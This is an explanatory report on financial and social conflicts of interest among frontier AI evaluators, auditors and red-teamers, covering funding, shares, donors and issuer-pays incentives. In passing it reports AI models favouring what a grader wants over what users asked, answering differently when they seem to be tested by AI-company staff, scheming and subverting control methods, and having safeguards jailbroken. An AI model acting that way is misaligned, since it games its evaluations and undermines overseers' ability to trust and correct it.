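# Financial conflicts of interest among the evaluators of frontier AI

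## Who assesses frontier AI, and what counts as a stake in the result?

A person has a financial conflict of interest when their job is to judge impartially but they could gain or lose money depending on their judgment. The concern here is with outsiders who test, audit, rank or forecast frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. A few companies develop these models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier models as those whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.

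Developers test their own models and usually describe the tests and safeguards for each new one in a published system card. Because the developer also wants to sell the model, readers have reason to discount what it reports, which is partly why outside assessors exist. But *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays and what becomes public. An assessor who depends on a company for these decisions therefore has something to lose if the company dislikes the result.

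### Who the assessors are

Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test a model or review the developer's safety claims. METR, a nonprofit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. It reviewed the methods and evidence behind Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The British government also runs an evaluator, the AI Security Institute. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a paper from the institute, gives the institute's mission as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are.

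An auditor has the narrower job of checking a company's practices or statements against a stated standard and giving an opinion. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the usual classification. An audit is first-party when a company audits its own products, second-party when a customer checks a supplier, and third-party when an "ostensibly independent" body is engaged for the purpose. "Ostensibly" matters because a consultant whom the company hires and pays can carry the third-party label, though some would not count that work as external oversight at all. Audits of frontier AI are very new. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of the Anthropic report among the first and place it at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

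Red-teamers attack a model to find its failures before others do. Firms such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs try to "jailbreak" models by getting past the safeguards that make them refuse harmful requests. At the AI Security Institute, experts either work through the steps of a set scenario, such as a particular crime, or start from a broad goal like "make a lot of money" and see how far the model gets. This takes so much human effort that they usually test each scenario only once. Whether red-teamers find failures therefore depends heavily on their skill and effort, which are hard to judge from a published summary.

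Benchmark makers write fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and leaderboards rank models by their scores. Stanford University's HELM is a well-known academic example. The US standards institute, NIST (2026), launched a programme in July that scores models on data their developers have not seen, so that nobody can train a model on the answers.

Forecasters estimate what future models will be able to do, or when. A forecast can stand alone or form part of an evaluation. According to Brundage and colleagues, when METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it extrapolated the likely growth of the company's capabilities using OpenAI's private statements about its expectations and plans.

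### Who relies on the results

Developers are the first to assess their own models. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of the companies that commission outside assessments, describes a two-stage process in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The developer first tests whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. If it has, the developer adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable for release. Outsiders can check the developer's tests, apply different ones, or lend expertise that the developer lacks. There is some evidence that outside assessment changes products, since British and American government testers have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

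Investors read assessments because a serious incident could damage a company or the whole industry. Insurers need them because they have almost no history from which to price the risks, and some have excluded AI-related harm from their policies for that reason. Governments use the results to prepare for new capabilities and to decide what to regulate, and businesses use them to choose which model to buy. The general public mostly learns of them through brief mentions in news reports.

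These findings may soon matter more. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down and proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies to verify the slowdown. Krywko observed in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that this would be auditors' most prominent task so far, and that no standard exists for a rigorous audit.

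### The kinds of stake

A stake is anything of value to the assessor that depends on what it reports or on how the assessed company fares. Medical research has established rules for financial stakes. The Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, counts the shares, share options, consulting income, honoraria and salary of staff members and of their spouses, domestic partners and dependent children.

Fees from the assessed company are the clearest example of a stake in the result. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the findings, the assessor has a reason to please the company, which can hire someone else next time. The size of the fee relative to the assessor's other income matters a great deal. Brundage and colleagues note that in other fields, a firm's dependence on one client is usually considered worrying when that client provides 10 or 15 percent of its annual fees. Assessors of frontier AI would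 find it hard to stay within that limit because there are so few frontier developers to work for.

Shares and options rise and fall in value with the company, no matter who pays for the assessment. Many experts on frontier AI hold them, and while a company is private, a former employee may struggle to sell at short notice. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 should make selling easier over time, but it also lets any assessor, or any assessor's spouse, buy shares. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83, and Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, reported a debut at $111.50, so a household with 1,000 shares bought at the offering price had an unrealized gain of $28,500. Index funds and retirement plans may soon hold the shares too, which would give a great many people a small indirect stake. The Mayo Clinic does not count mutual funds over which the staff member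 has no direct oversight, but there is no settled rule on such holdings for AI auditors.

An evaluator's investors or owners may also have a stake in the AI company it tests. If a venture fund owns part of a testing firm and a larger part of an AI company, a harsh report on that company can cost the fund more than it will ever earn from the testing firm. The tester who writes the report may own nothing in the AI company but still answer to a board on which the fund has a seat. The fund then has a financial interest in the strict sense, and this interest puts pressure on the tester through the board.

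An evaluator also has a strictly financial stake when it sells other products to the company it evaluates. An auditor might sell the developer software, training data, or advice on fixing problems the audit found, and these sales can be worth more than the audit itself. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid evaluators to sell repairs or advice to the companies they evaluate, by analogy with the American rules for financial auditors. Such sales can bias an evaluator toward harsher findings, since a firm that sells repairs profits from finding faults.

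The remaining stakes work like money, although most of them would never appear on a form that asks only about income and shares.

Donors are a borderline case. A nonprofit evaluator can refuse all company money and still depend on gifts from people whose wealth is in AI shares. The evaluator owns none of those shares and loses funding only if the donors become poorer or take offence. Some evaluators try to avoid such funding. METR, for example, refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

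In-kind support means free model access, computing, equipment or tokens (the small units of text by which companies bill for model use). It saves the evaluator money, sometimes a lot, and the developer can withdraw it.

Future access may be worth more to an evaluator than any gift, because pre-release evaluations are impossible without it. Brundage and colleagues describe an implicit pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that might put access at risk. Researchers who test models on their own initiative can face more direct pressure. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) mentions loss of access and legal threats.

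Job prospects matter because evaluators' staff have the skills that AI companies hire for, and anyone hoping for an offer has a reason to avoid antagonising those companies. People also move from developers to evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised workforce numbered only a few hundred full-time people around the end of 2025, with perhaps 15 to 20 of them at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. With a pool that small, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a blanket ban on people with past ties to a developer as both impractical and undesirable.

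An assessor's reputation can also depend on an earlier claim. Someone who has publicly called a model safe, or publicly predicted disaster, looks worse if the next result points the other way. This counts as a stake even if no company pays the assessor, because reputation brings in grants, clients and jobs. Political conviction can also bias a judgment without any such reward, and Kalkar and colleagues call for research on how to gauge it.

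### Independence in fact and in appearance

An assessor is independent in fact when it is free of influence, and independent in appearance when a reasonable, informed outsider would see it as free of influence. Outsiders can learn about a shareholding and consider how it looks, but they cannot confirm that it played no part in someone's judgment. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Conflicts of Interest* (2020), the staff policy of a US research centre, applies the appearance test, which is whether a reasonable person who knew the facts would question the individual's impartiality. Under the policy, an apparent conflict can damage the laboratory's reputation just as much as a real one.

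The appearance of a conflict matters more in frontier AI because so much of the evidence is confidential. Readers who see only a summary cannot rerun the tests, so they have to trust the assessor. A hidden stake removes the grounds for that trust, even if the work was excellent.

A person can have a conflict of interest without having done anything wrong. The Mayo Clinic's rules for the board that reviews research on human subjects define a conflict as any interest that could reasonably be expected to affect a member's objectivity. An evaluator who owns shares in a developer has a conflict even if she acts against her own interest by reporting a flaw that delays its next model. A colleague who owns no shares may still run a careless test and pass a dangerous model. Knowing that an evaluator owns shares gives a reader good reason to check her findings more closely, but establishing bias requires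 further evidence, such as a pattern in which assessors with a stake report milder results than assessors without one on the same models.

### Issuer-pays, and how far the comparison with finance holds

In an issuer-pays arrangement, the party that receives a rating chooses the rater and pays for it. The term comes from the bond market, where companies and banks borrow from investors by issuing bonds. Investors rely on credit rating agencies to estimate how likely a default is, or how much they should expect to lose, but the issuer pays for the rating. An issuer that dislikes one agency's grade can approach another and use only the most favourable, which is known as rating shopping. Kalkar and colleagues recount that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks did this with bundles of risky mortgages until they had the top grade, and the bundles later lost their value. Jerome Fons, a former managing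 director at the rating agency Moody's, testified that "a large part of the blame" lay with issuer-pays and rating shopping, according to WatersTechnology's *'Issuer-Pays' Rating Model Draws Fire*. The arrangement is the same when a frontier AI company chooses and pays its own evaluator. The term does not cover an evaluator funded by donations or an academic benchmark that anyone can run.

Wall Street stock research offers a different comparison. Analysts at investment banks told clients which shares to buy while their banks sought fees from the companies that issued those shares for managing share sales. The companies paid the banks for that service rather than for the research, much as a developer might pay its auditor for consulting.

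These two cases are useful because regulators eventually intervened in both, and because researchers could compare the ratings and recommendations with how the bonds and shares later performed. Neither problem has gone away entirely. In July, Segram (2026) was still asking who pays the rating agency and how it manages the conflict, this time in private credit, which is lending outside the banks and public bond markets.

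The comparison with credit ratings fails where the finance evidence is strongest, in checking ratings against later defaults. If an agency gives each of 1,000 bonds a 1 percent chance of default within a year, about ten should default. If sixty do, the ratings were probably too generous, though bonds tend to default together in a bad year and a study has to allow for that. An assessor might put the chance that a new model causes a catastrophe within a year at 1 in 1,000, while a critic puts it at 1 in 100. The assessor thus gives a year without a catastrophe a probability of 0.999, and the critic gives it 0.99. If none occurs, someone who began with even odds between them should favour the assessor by about 1.009 to 1. Ten such years, treated as independent, would bring the odds to only about 1.09 to 1. A tenfold understatement of the risk could therefore go unnoticed for a very long time.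 And if the developer added safeguards after a warning, a year without a catastrophe may mean that the warning worked.

AI assessment is also much newer than credit rating. US regulators have used credit ratings for official purposes since the mid-1970s, according to the NAIC, whereas the AI Security Institute considers the science of evaluation too new to certify that a system is safe. When an AI assessor gets something wrong, crude methods are therefore a plausible alternative explanation to self-interest. AI models can also react to who is testing them, while a borrower's chance of default does not depend on which analyst reads the accounts. Krywko reported that Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, kept the tasks the same and varied only the user's stated identity. Transluce found that models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI company, though the effects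 were small on average.

Some AI findings can be checked later. A second team can rerun a benchmark or break a safeguard that the first team passed, and a dated forecast can be compared with what happened. A study could use such checks to compare assessors who have a stake in the result with those who have none, much as researchers have done in finance.

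## Who pays for and owns the safety evaluators?

Researchers need to know which assessors have a stake before they can compare them with those who have none. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary 2026 study for the machine-learning conference ICML, traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the organisation that ran it, and then to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68 percent (about 353) were internal and the remaining 166 or so were external.

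The outside work came from a small group of organisations that recurred across different developers' cards, and some of them took funding from developers they helped to evaluate. Much of the money came from a small set of foundations, companies and governments. With so few evaluators and large funders, some overlap would occur even if every funder chose at random, but the researchers found significantly more concentration than chance alone would produce. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, though the concentration could still have innocent causes. Few foundations support this kind of work, and a funder that has looked into the field for one grant is likely to make a second.

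The map includes only the ties that evaluators and funders disclose. It omits unannounced contracts and anonymous gifts, so the true number of ties to developers is probably higher. Hidden grants from the same few foundations would make funding more concentrated than the map shows, while hundreds of undisclosed small donors would make it less concentrated. The system cards are also selective, since a developer decides which evaluations to cite and can leave out one that went badly.

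### Evaluators that take no fees

Most of METR's funding comes from donations. Its first large grant came through The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, and its other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also receives public money from the AI Security Institute, which is itself an evaluator, and a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks. METR has not accepted money from AI companies, and it assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release under an unpaid agreement (METR, 2026).

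METR's rule on gifts has become stricter. It was once open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Covering donations made at their direction matters because many wealthy people give through funds that another organisation legally owns, and an employee could otherwise recommend a grant from one. The rule as worded there doesn't mention former employees who kept their shares, or outside investors.

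AI companies give METR free tokens, in amounts that METR calls significant. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that these tokens are as good as cash, because they are the main product the companies sell and METR's would fetch many millions of dollars. Gyges does not suspect METR of selling them. The resale price probably overstates what the tokens cost the developer, but the most important figures for METR's independence are how much it would have to raise from donors to replace them and how much of its research would stop if it couldn't.

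AVERI, an auditing nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, also refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts credits for model use from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that when Brundage was asked whether Google DeepMind had paid for an audit, he replied that AVERI "didn't take any compensation for this work". Support from several competing companies makes an evaluator less dependent on any one of them, but it doesn't help if a finding is unwelcome to all of them, such as evidence that a safeguard they all use does not work.

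Transluce, also a nonprofit, has agreed to place staff inside OpenAI for six weeks from early December 2026 to examine how well the company's internal tests catch behaviour such as deception. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment for the pilot. OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide devices and a workspace. It must also approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for conflicts of interest.

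Taxpayers fund government institutes, so no developer can cut their budgets. A government can still have a stake if it wants AI companies to invest in the country or if its departments rely on their models. Brundage and colleagues found that all the specialised private auditing organisations they identified were in the United States or the United Kingdom, but several other governments test frontier models, and in 2024 they set up an international network to run joint tests. An institute abroad has less reason to protect an American company, though it may want its own country's developers to look good by comparison.

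### Firms with investors, products and possible buyers

Apollo Research began in 2023 as a project under the charity Rethink Priorities. It now sells a monitoring product called Watcher alongside its research. In November 2026 it announced a pilot in which six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert the methods meant to align or control them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions for the team, including whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about such subversion. A finding that no one could would give companies more reason to buy monitoring products, so Apollo has a small financial interest in that result. Any fees from developers would give it an interest in a more favorable one, and the share of its income that comes from those fees would be the most useful single number for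 judging its independence.

Apollo has also previously worked with OpenAI to test training that OpenAI had designed to stop models from scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims of their own. An assessor may be reluctant to contradict its own published findings. But the earlier work included results that a company would be unlikely to publicise. One joint study showed that as reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favour what the grader wanted over what the user had asked for.

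Goodfire has more visible financial ties. It is a start-up in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, invested in it in April 2025. Menlo Ventures, which led that funding round, was also a large investor in Anthropic. Goodfire now inspects OpenAI's models from the inside, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists it as one of four outside assessors, with Apollo, METR and Transluce.

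OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with the firm several times while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches over the summer, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Altman took a particular interest in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. At $5 billion, a 1 percent stake in Goodfire would have been worth $50 million.

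Goodfire reportedly turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise, which could mean worth more money or more useful to others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, tells readers to draw their own conclusions about Goodfire's motives. A firm that declines such an offer is evidently not seeking the quickest payout, but it could still sell later, and Goodfire's shareholders still own something that OpenAI once wanted to buy. They would lose if OpenAI became hostile. One of them, Anthropic, also competes with OpenAI and could profit from bad news about it. These interests point in opposite directions, but readers can't assume that they cancel out.

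The conflict of interest matters somewhat less here because Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to debug training and make the models safer, although Goodfire will also publish some results. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. A consultant who helps a client find faults has a strong incentive to find them. The conflict matters more if OpenAI or anyone else cites Goodfire's involvement as outside assurance that the models are safe.

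Irregular, a security firm that tests models for dangerous hacking abilities, was called Pattern Labs until September 2025. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named Pattern Labs, METR and Apollo as independent labs that had worked with early versions of its o3 model. When Pattern Labs became Irregular, it also announced $80 million in funding, in rounds led by the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Sequoia had already invested in OpenAI, so it had a stake in both a tester and a company that the tester assessed. Nothing on the public record suggests that Sequoia has ever tried to influence a test.

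Gray Swan builds red-teaming tools and runs public contests in breaking models' safeguards. One of its founders, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and went on to chair its Safety and Security Committee. In January 2025, OpenAI's system card for its o3-mini model included results from a contest on Gray Swan's platform. Kolter thus helped to oversee safety at a company whose model Gray Swan had tested. The same committee will receive the unredacted version of Transluce's findings.

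OpenAI pays the individual experts in its outside red-teaming network, set up in 2023, for the projects they join, and many of those projects require non-disclosure agreements. It has published some of its confidentiality and publication terms for outside testers. Other red-teamers are paid only if they succeed. In 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, a single method that works on many different questions. Such a bounty gives red-teamers a financial reason to find faults, while those paid by the hour benefit from being invited back. But the company still decides what counts as a fault, and red-teamers bound to secrecy can't appeal to the public if the company rejects their claims.

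AI developers have shown interest in other firms in this business besides Goodfire. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would acquire Promptfoo, whose software lets businesses red-team their own AI applications. Later that year, according to The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business*, it held early talks about buying Trail of Bits, which finds and fixes weaknesses in open-source software. Neither firm's main business is judging whether a frontier model is safe to release, so the direct loss to outside scrutiny is small. The effect on other start-ups may be larger, because founders who have seen competitors sell to an AI developer know that the buyer for their own firm may be one of the few companies whose models it tests.

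### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

The best-known dispute over an individual's shares in a testing firm concerned legislation rather than pleasing a developer. In 2024 California's legislature was debating SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and hire outside auditors every year. Dan Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill, and held equity in Gray Swan, which publicly launched its safety-testing products that July.

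Opponents of the bill argued that Hendrycks stood to profit from a law he was promoting, because developers would need to buy the kind of service that Gray Swan sold. Many of these critics had themselves invested in AI companies that the bill would have regulated. Within days, Hendrycks announced that he would stay on as an unpaid adviser and that he would give up his equity to send a clear signal. He invited his venture capitalist critics to give up their own holdings too.

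The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting among other things that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models. No evidence emerged that the shares had shaped Hendrycks's views, and he had warned about AI risk well before Gray Swan existed. The objection to his holding them was still fair, because an informed outsider could reasonably wonder about his motive until he sold the shares or gave them up. Only that step could fully resolve the question. A founder with income from elsewhere can give up a young firm's shares more easily than a donor can divest from the fortune that pays for the donations.

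### Donors who own shares in AI companies

The sharpest recent criticism has been of the nonprofits that refuse company money. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities help to create evaluators, and staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were called "Cleaner Futures". The criticism is aimed at the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association that evaluation organisations founded in December 2025 and that has called on companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators.

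Gyges makes a narrower case against METR and traces the money through Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Coefficient has directed about $7 billion since 2014, most of it from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to the technology news site TNW. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, which listed him as a participant when it announced its first funding round in May 2021.

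The links to METR differ considerably in age and strength. The oldest is well established. Open Philanthropy funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team before becoming a separate organisation in 2023. Gyges accepts that METR has since mostly ended that link.

The more recent link is a $10 million grant to METR from a Coefficient-funded programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that Coefficient gave RAND the money on the understanding that it would go to METR, but concedes that this can't be proved. METR's published list of supporters names neither Coefficient nor RAND, though it also mentions "many others". Even if there was no such understanding, the money would still have come from a fortune partly invested in Anthropic. But if RAND chose METR independently, Coefficient had no obvious way to reward or punish METR for a particular report,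 so the grant would be weak evidence of influence.

METR's list contains closer links that don't pass through Coefficient. It includes grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's 2021 funding round. It also includes Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy. Eric Schmidt invested in the same round. Either man may have sold or given away his shares since then. But as far as the public record goes, these are ties between early Anthropic investors and METR's current funding, and they are easier to document than the route through RAND.

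Gyges describes Anthropic as a trillion-dollar business. At that value, a donor with a tenth of 1 percent of the company would own $1 billion in shares, and a report that lowered the price by 1 percent would cost the donor $10 million, as much as the whole RAND grant. This could affect a finding only if the donor would blame the evaluator, and the evaluator expected the donor to react and needed the money badly enough to care. An evaluator with thirty donors who give similar amounts could lose one without much harm, unlike one that gets half its income from a single source. METR names many of its donors but doesn't say how much they gave, so outsiders can't tell which of these it more closely resembles.

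Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some of these billionaires have already moved their shares into charitable vehicles. That is a good answer to the suspicion of private greed, because the donor no longer gets richer when the share price rises. It is a weaker answer to the concern about influence, because the charity's grant budget still rises and falls with the value of the AI company, and the evaluator still depends on that budget.

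Several of the donors funded work on AI risk long before any of these evaluators existed, and people who fear a catastrophe have reason to want honest warnings, even ones that lose them money. But a donor who fears AI and also owns part of Anthropic might sincerely believe that Anthropic is the safest developer and prefer evaluators who agree. That preference could affect which evaluators get funded and grow without anyone giving an instruction.

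Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to keep a list of relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests that might cause a conflict, and to update it at least once a year. The legal team can then bring in an independent reviewer or take the person off the grant. Staff may not trade in companies on a restricted list. The published summary of the policy covers staff but not the holdings of the donors whose money they give away.

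This dependence is likely to grow. TNW reports an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees together have about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Paying out 10 percent a year would mean $37 billion in new giving annually. TNW concludes that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming a "derivative" of the companies' valuations. Only a small share of this money would go to evaluators, but they are small organisations, and that share could exceed all their current funding. It would also fall in a market crash, when investors might be most eager to know whether a model was safe. Some evaluators' own finances are similarly exposed. Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks and publishes forecasts, invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor stocks.

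### Marriages, friendships and former jobs

The personal ties are better documented than the financial ones, partly because METR has acknowledged them. METR disclosed, in a passage Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

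Some of these ties already exist. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of a security incident involving OpenAI's models and the AI company Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR, which took part in the investigation, replied that Christiano joined only after it had ended. That timing does not rule out that he and the foundation were already discussing the appointment during the investigation, which would have mattered almost as much.

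Holden Karnofsky's conflict is harder to date because his ties have changed over time. He used to run Open Philanthropy, and METR thanked him in some of its early publications. He now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He therefore has a strong present interest in Anthropic, but he no longer has power over grants that could reach METR. Gyges adds that several prominent METR employees previously held senior roles at Coefficient. Having once worked for a grantmaker doesn't give someone a reason to expect money from an AI company today, although it may help to explain why people at METR and Coefficient trust each other.

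The same distinction applies to much of Bak-Coleman's evidence. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, another member of the AI Evaluator Forum, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and later worked at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds now support METR. These connections show how small the field is, and they make evaluators less likely to criticise one another. They would involve a financial stake in an AI company only if the person still held shares, was owed deferred pay or had a realistic prospect of returning, which a list of past employers can't show.

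People also move from developers to evaluators. METR recently hired at least one person from Anthropic, according to Curi. AI companies and safety officials defend such moves by saying that the research community has always been close-knit and that people who have built frontier models are well suited to judging them. Critics can accept both points and still object to the rest of the arrangement. Someone who leaves Anthropic for METR brings knowledge that METR could hardly get elsewhere, but may still own Anthropic shares, and a reader of METR's next report on Anthropic would want to know whether they do.

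METR's work gives some reason to doubt the harshest version of the charge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says that METR's recent report on how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development worried people in the field and prompted calls for regulation. An evaluator that existed to protect Anthropic would have had little reason to publish that report. Still, evidence that a company's AI can accelerate research can impress investors as much as it alarms legislators, so a single report of this kind can't show in which direction financial pressure pushes an evaluator.

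## How can a stake change a finding?

An evaluator with a stake in an AI company can misreport a result on purpose. But even when every evaluator is honest, the published record can favor the company if the company chooses which results to publish or if the evaluators are unknowingly biased.

### Shading a report to keep a client

Take an evaluator that has found a problem and is deciding whether to play it down. Let q be the added chance of losing the client after an adverse report, V the value of that client's future work, d the chance that someone catches the evaluator shading its report, and R what it loses if they do. Shading pays when

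q × V > d × R

Suppose an evaluator expects $5 million of future work from a client, and an adverse report would raise the chance of losing that client by 30 percentage points. An honest report then has an expected cost of $1.5 million. If softening the report carries a 5 percent chance of detection, and detection would cost the evaluator $20 million, the expected cost of softening it is only $1 million. An evaluator that cared only about money would soften the report and come out $500,000 ahead on average. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues raise this concern in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* about third-party evaluators that need repeat business from AI companies to survive.

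Most evaluators do care about other things, and a conscience adds a deterrent to the right-hand side of the condition. The condition still helps show what a reform would have to achieve.

| Term | In the example | Shading stops paying | Reforms that change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | 0.3 | below 0.2 | Contracts the client can't end early; an outside body that assigns evaluators |
| V | $5 million | below about $3.3 million | Bans on selling the client other services; limits on income from one client; compulsory rotation |
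| d | 0.05 | above 0.075 | Repeat tests by a second team; published methods; inspections |
| R | $20 million | above $30 million | Fines; legal liability; loss of accreditation |

Because the terms are multiplied, a reform that raises one can fail if another stays too low. If the chance of detection were 0.5 percent, doubling R to $40 million would raise the expected penalty from $100,000 to $200,000, still far below $1.5 million.

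The person who writes the report can also have different financial incentives from the firm. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein, 1997) describes the audit of Phar-Mor, an American drugstore chain that overstated its earnings by $985 million over three years. Investors sued the auditor, Coopers & Lybrand, and a jury found it liable. The investors argued that the partner in charge was eager for business because the firm had denied him extra profit-sharing for selling too little. A partner in that position may gain personally from keeping the client, while the whole firm shares the losses from a scandal.

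*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models rating agencies mathematically, using much the same comparison. Good investments never default, and bad ones sometimes do. The agency gets an imperfect private signal of whether an investment is good or bad and proposes a rating, and the issuer pays only if it wants that rating published. No issuer pays for a bad rating, so q is effectively 1 and V is the fee. If the agency rates an investment as good against its own signal and the investment defaults, investors find out and ignore the agency from then on. The agency therefore inflates its ratings whenever the fee is larger than its future profits multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

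The economists concede that it is somewhat extreme to assume investors can always tell a lie from an honest mistake after a default. Without that assumption, d would be smaller and inflation more tempting. They also find that making issuers pay upfront, whatever the rating, removes the incentive to inflate. That result covers only a single fee, because upfront payment protects this year's income but does not change V, the value of the client's future work.

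### Honest estimates, selectively published

Suppose a developer commissions three teams to estimate the chance that its new model will cause a serious security breach within a year. All three are honest and unbiased, and their errors are independent and follow the same normal distribution. The developer publishes only the lowest estimate. On average, that estimate will be about 0.85 standard deviations below the true risk. If the true risk is 10 percent and the standard deviation is 2 percentage points, the published figure will average about 8.3 percent. It will be too low seven times in eight, because it is too high only when all three teams overestimate.

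With ten teams, the average error grows to about 1.5 standard deviations. It shrinks if the teams share data or methods, because their errors then tend to be correlated. At a correlation of 0.75, the average error for three teams is half what it would be if their errors were independent. Readers can correct for the selection if they know how many estimates the developer commissioned and how widely such estimates usually vary, but not if they see one report and assume it is the only one.

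*Ratings shopping and asset complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models issuers who shop for ratings before auctioning their assets. Agencies' ratings of a simple asset are close together, so the issuer gains little by shopping around, but ratings of a sufficiently complex asset differ enough to make shopping worthwhile. Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, so payment alone could not explain why ratings became inflated only in the years before the 2008 crisis. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that an increase in asset complexity could explain the timing, even if every agency's forecast was unbiased.

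Frontier AI models are about as complex as anything that outsiders assess. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international conference, notes that people often discover the models' unexpected abilities and limitations only after release. Honest evaluators are therefore likely to disagree widely, and a developer has the most to gain from choosing among evaluators when they disagree.

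More competition does not solve the problem. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, two truthful agencies serve the market worse than one truthful agency, because the issuer has more chances to find a favourable rating and sell to investors who take it at face value. Two truthful agencies are still better than one that inflates its ratings. The market does best when issuers must buy a rating from both agencies, because issuers then cannot shop for a favourable rating and neither agency has a reason to inflate. For AI, this suggests that new evaluators would help more if developers had to publish every assessment they commissioned.

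That rule would still miss some selection. A developer can informally consult several evaluators and hire the one whose methods seem most likely to produce a pass, so that no unfavourable report exists. It can also choose among versions of its own model. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) illustrates this concern with Meta's private testing of 27 variants on a public leaderboard.

### Bias that the assessor does not notice

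The shading condition and the shopping models assume that the assessor forms an accurate view before anyone distorts it. Bazerman and colleagues disagree. They think bias usually enters earlier, while people are still making a judgement.

In experiments based on a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle, participants took the role of plaintiff or defendant, read the same documents and predicted what an impartial judge had awarded. Plaintiffs predicted much higher awards than defendants did. Paying people for accurate predictions made no measurable difference, and neither did having them write an essay for the other side. Participants who were told about the bias became convinced that their opponent would suffer from it but that they would not. The bias shrank substantially when people learned their role only after reading the documents. AI evaluators could similarly have people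 grade a model's answers before they know which company made it.

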